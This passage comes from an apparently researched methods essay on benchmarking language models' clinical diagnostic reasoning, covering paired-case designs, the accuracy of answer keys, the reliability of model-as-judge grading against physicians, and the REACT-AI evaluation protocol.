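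The Bias Trap Rate in *MamaBench* also differs from the measure of the same name in MedEinst. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that kept the original diagnosis, while *MamaBench* counts any wrong answer to the edited case. GPT-4o's 36% therefore includes an unknown number of answers that named a third disease.

### Problems that survive the design

The knowledge check is hard to make complete. A model might recognise ectopic pregnancy from a textbook description but lack the knowledge that it can occur after sterilisation, and so reject it in a woman whose history includes the operation. *MedEvo* (2026) classifies diagnostic mistakes with a scheme that includes this type of error, in which a model has learned a rule but not an exception to it. The scheme allows the label "knowledge gap" only if there is evidence that the model lacks the rule.

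Such gaps could explain the entire result in the worked example. Suppose the model lacked knowledge of the second disease in 15 of the 30 pairs that it got right only in the original, but in none of the 12 pairs that had the opposite result. Removing those 15 would leave 15 pairs against 12, and the chi-square would drop to 0.33.

A wrong or ambiguous answer key can have a similar effect. Even clinicians who write their own cases don't always agree on the answers. In *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026), a panel of five clinicians prepared seven urgent-care cases and dropped two because they couldn't all agree on the ideal answer.

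Physicians who haven't seen the key can help identify bad pairs. For irrelevant edits, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 across the edits and the three triage decisions. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but it was stable largely because the study had removed the cases on which their majority changed. Using one group of physicians to select the cases and another for the comparison would avoid this problem. For deciding edits, researchers should keep only pairs in which most of the first group switches to the intended diagnosis.

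An edited case may also read oddly, and a model could misdiagnose it because of the wording rather than the medical content. For this reason, Chen and colleagues had language models rate the fluency and plausibility of their edited cases. A stricter check would show readers both versions and ask which one is edited. If they guessed right much more than half the time, the edit would be noticeable. The irrelevant edit controls for this problem only if it is equally noticeable.

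### Who marks the answers

Studies increasingly use another language model to grade free-text answers. Across 13 healthcare studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the grading models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

An 83% agreement rate may be too low for paired cases. Suppose the judge marks a random 17% of answers incorrectly. Even if the model's true results were identical in both versions of every pair, these errors would make 2 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 28%, of pairs discordant. That is about 56 of 200 pairs, more than the 42 in the worked example. Random errors would mostly hide a real fall in accuracy, but systematic errors could create a false one, for example if the judge marked common diagnoses more leniently and the edited cases had rarer ones.

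How closely model judges agree with physicians depends heavily on the task. Buckley and colleagues compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with physicians as judges. When scoring lists of diagnoses for NEJM cases, the best model agreed with physicians 87% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 92% of the time. On a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% agreement, about the same as physicians with one another, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 30% and 28%. Scoring a single diagnosis against a reference answer is therefore much safer to automate than scoring reasoning.

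Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that pooling four judges did not improve agreement with clinicians, and notes that all four could agree and still be wrong. Human markers are also an imperfect standard. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models matched the main expert panel more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel marked only 30 cases.

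Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's reliability, because two markers who each call 90% of answers correct at random will agree 82% of the time. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 points. In the 200-case study, physicians could mark every discordant pair and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version each answer came from.

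### What existing instruments cover

In a review revised in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues examined which parts of clinical reasoning the available rubrics and benchmarks measure. They divided expressed reasoning into six provisional dimensions and found no instrument that covers all six.

| Dimension | What exists | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the patient's problem | Rubrics for students' and doctors' notes | Whether they are reliable for model output |
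| Differential diagnosis and management | Benchmarks with physician-written criteria or reference reasoning | Whether the written reasoning produced the answer |
| Following a record over time | Questions that span several dates | Whether the model knows when a later entry replaces an earlier one |
| Responding to a changed finding | Paired cases in maternal and child health | Other specialties and long records |
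| Expressing the right uncertainty | Script concordance tests, and a test of whether models preserve words such as "possible" | Uncertainty that changes as a record grows |
| Faithfulness of the explanation | One test described as removing reasoning steps one at a time | Free-text answers and long records |

The review is a useful overview, but a single reviewer screened the sources and did not keep a complete search log. It omits MedEinst, which covers 49 diseases and extends paired testing well beyond maternal and child health. Like Afolabi and colleagues, it describes their faithfulness test as removing reasoning steps, but the test hid the passages of the question that those steps quoted. It also repeats their mistaken claim that the edits improved answers about as often as they harmed them.

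Jiang and colleagues are right that a checklist can't measure faithfulness, and the same limit applies to more elaborate checks of the text. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) compares a model's reasoning with a structured profile of each disease and flags missing tests, ignored contradictions and unresolved alternatives. This can find bad reasoning behind a correct diagnosis, but good written reasoning could still be post-hoc.

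Agha and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their protocol for REACT-AI, published in September 2026. They state that the instrument scores the quality of written reasoning, not its faithfulness to the model's internal computation. It has 13 items in four domains: data gathering, interpretation, management, and reflection on one's own thinking. Markers give each item 1 to 3 points by matching the text to written descriptions of each level. The total score is the sum of the four domain averages and ranges from 4 to 12.

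The protocol includes several parts of the design above. Its cases are new and unpublished. Models from six developers answer each case three times in a standard mode and three times in a reasoning mode, which gives 180 answers to the first five cases and 3,600 to a further 100. Medical students and five independent experts answer the same first five cases. Four separate panels of clinicians write the cases, set the standards, answer as experts and mark the responses.

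Agha and colleagues also restrict automated marking more tightly than most studies do. No model may judge models from its own developer, except in a separate measurement of self-preference. Humans will continue to mark each item unless the model judges reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75 against human markers on that item. The kappa threshold is demanding, since clinicians using the original REACT tool reached only 0.56 with one another.

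The protocol has one paired edit, which rewrites the prompt in Gulf English without changing the clinical content. This can show whether wording alone changes a model's answer, but not whether the model would change its diagnosis if a deciding finding changed. A model that matched every patient to a template could still write a full differential, acknowledge uncertainty and score well on the protocol.

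The researchers submitted the protocol before generating any model answers. They expect results in winter 2027, about 18 months after they fixed the model versions. Adding a second copy of each of the 100 later cases, with the deciding finding changed, would require another 3,600 answers. It would test whether the models' diagnoses change with that finding, which the current scores can't measure.
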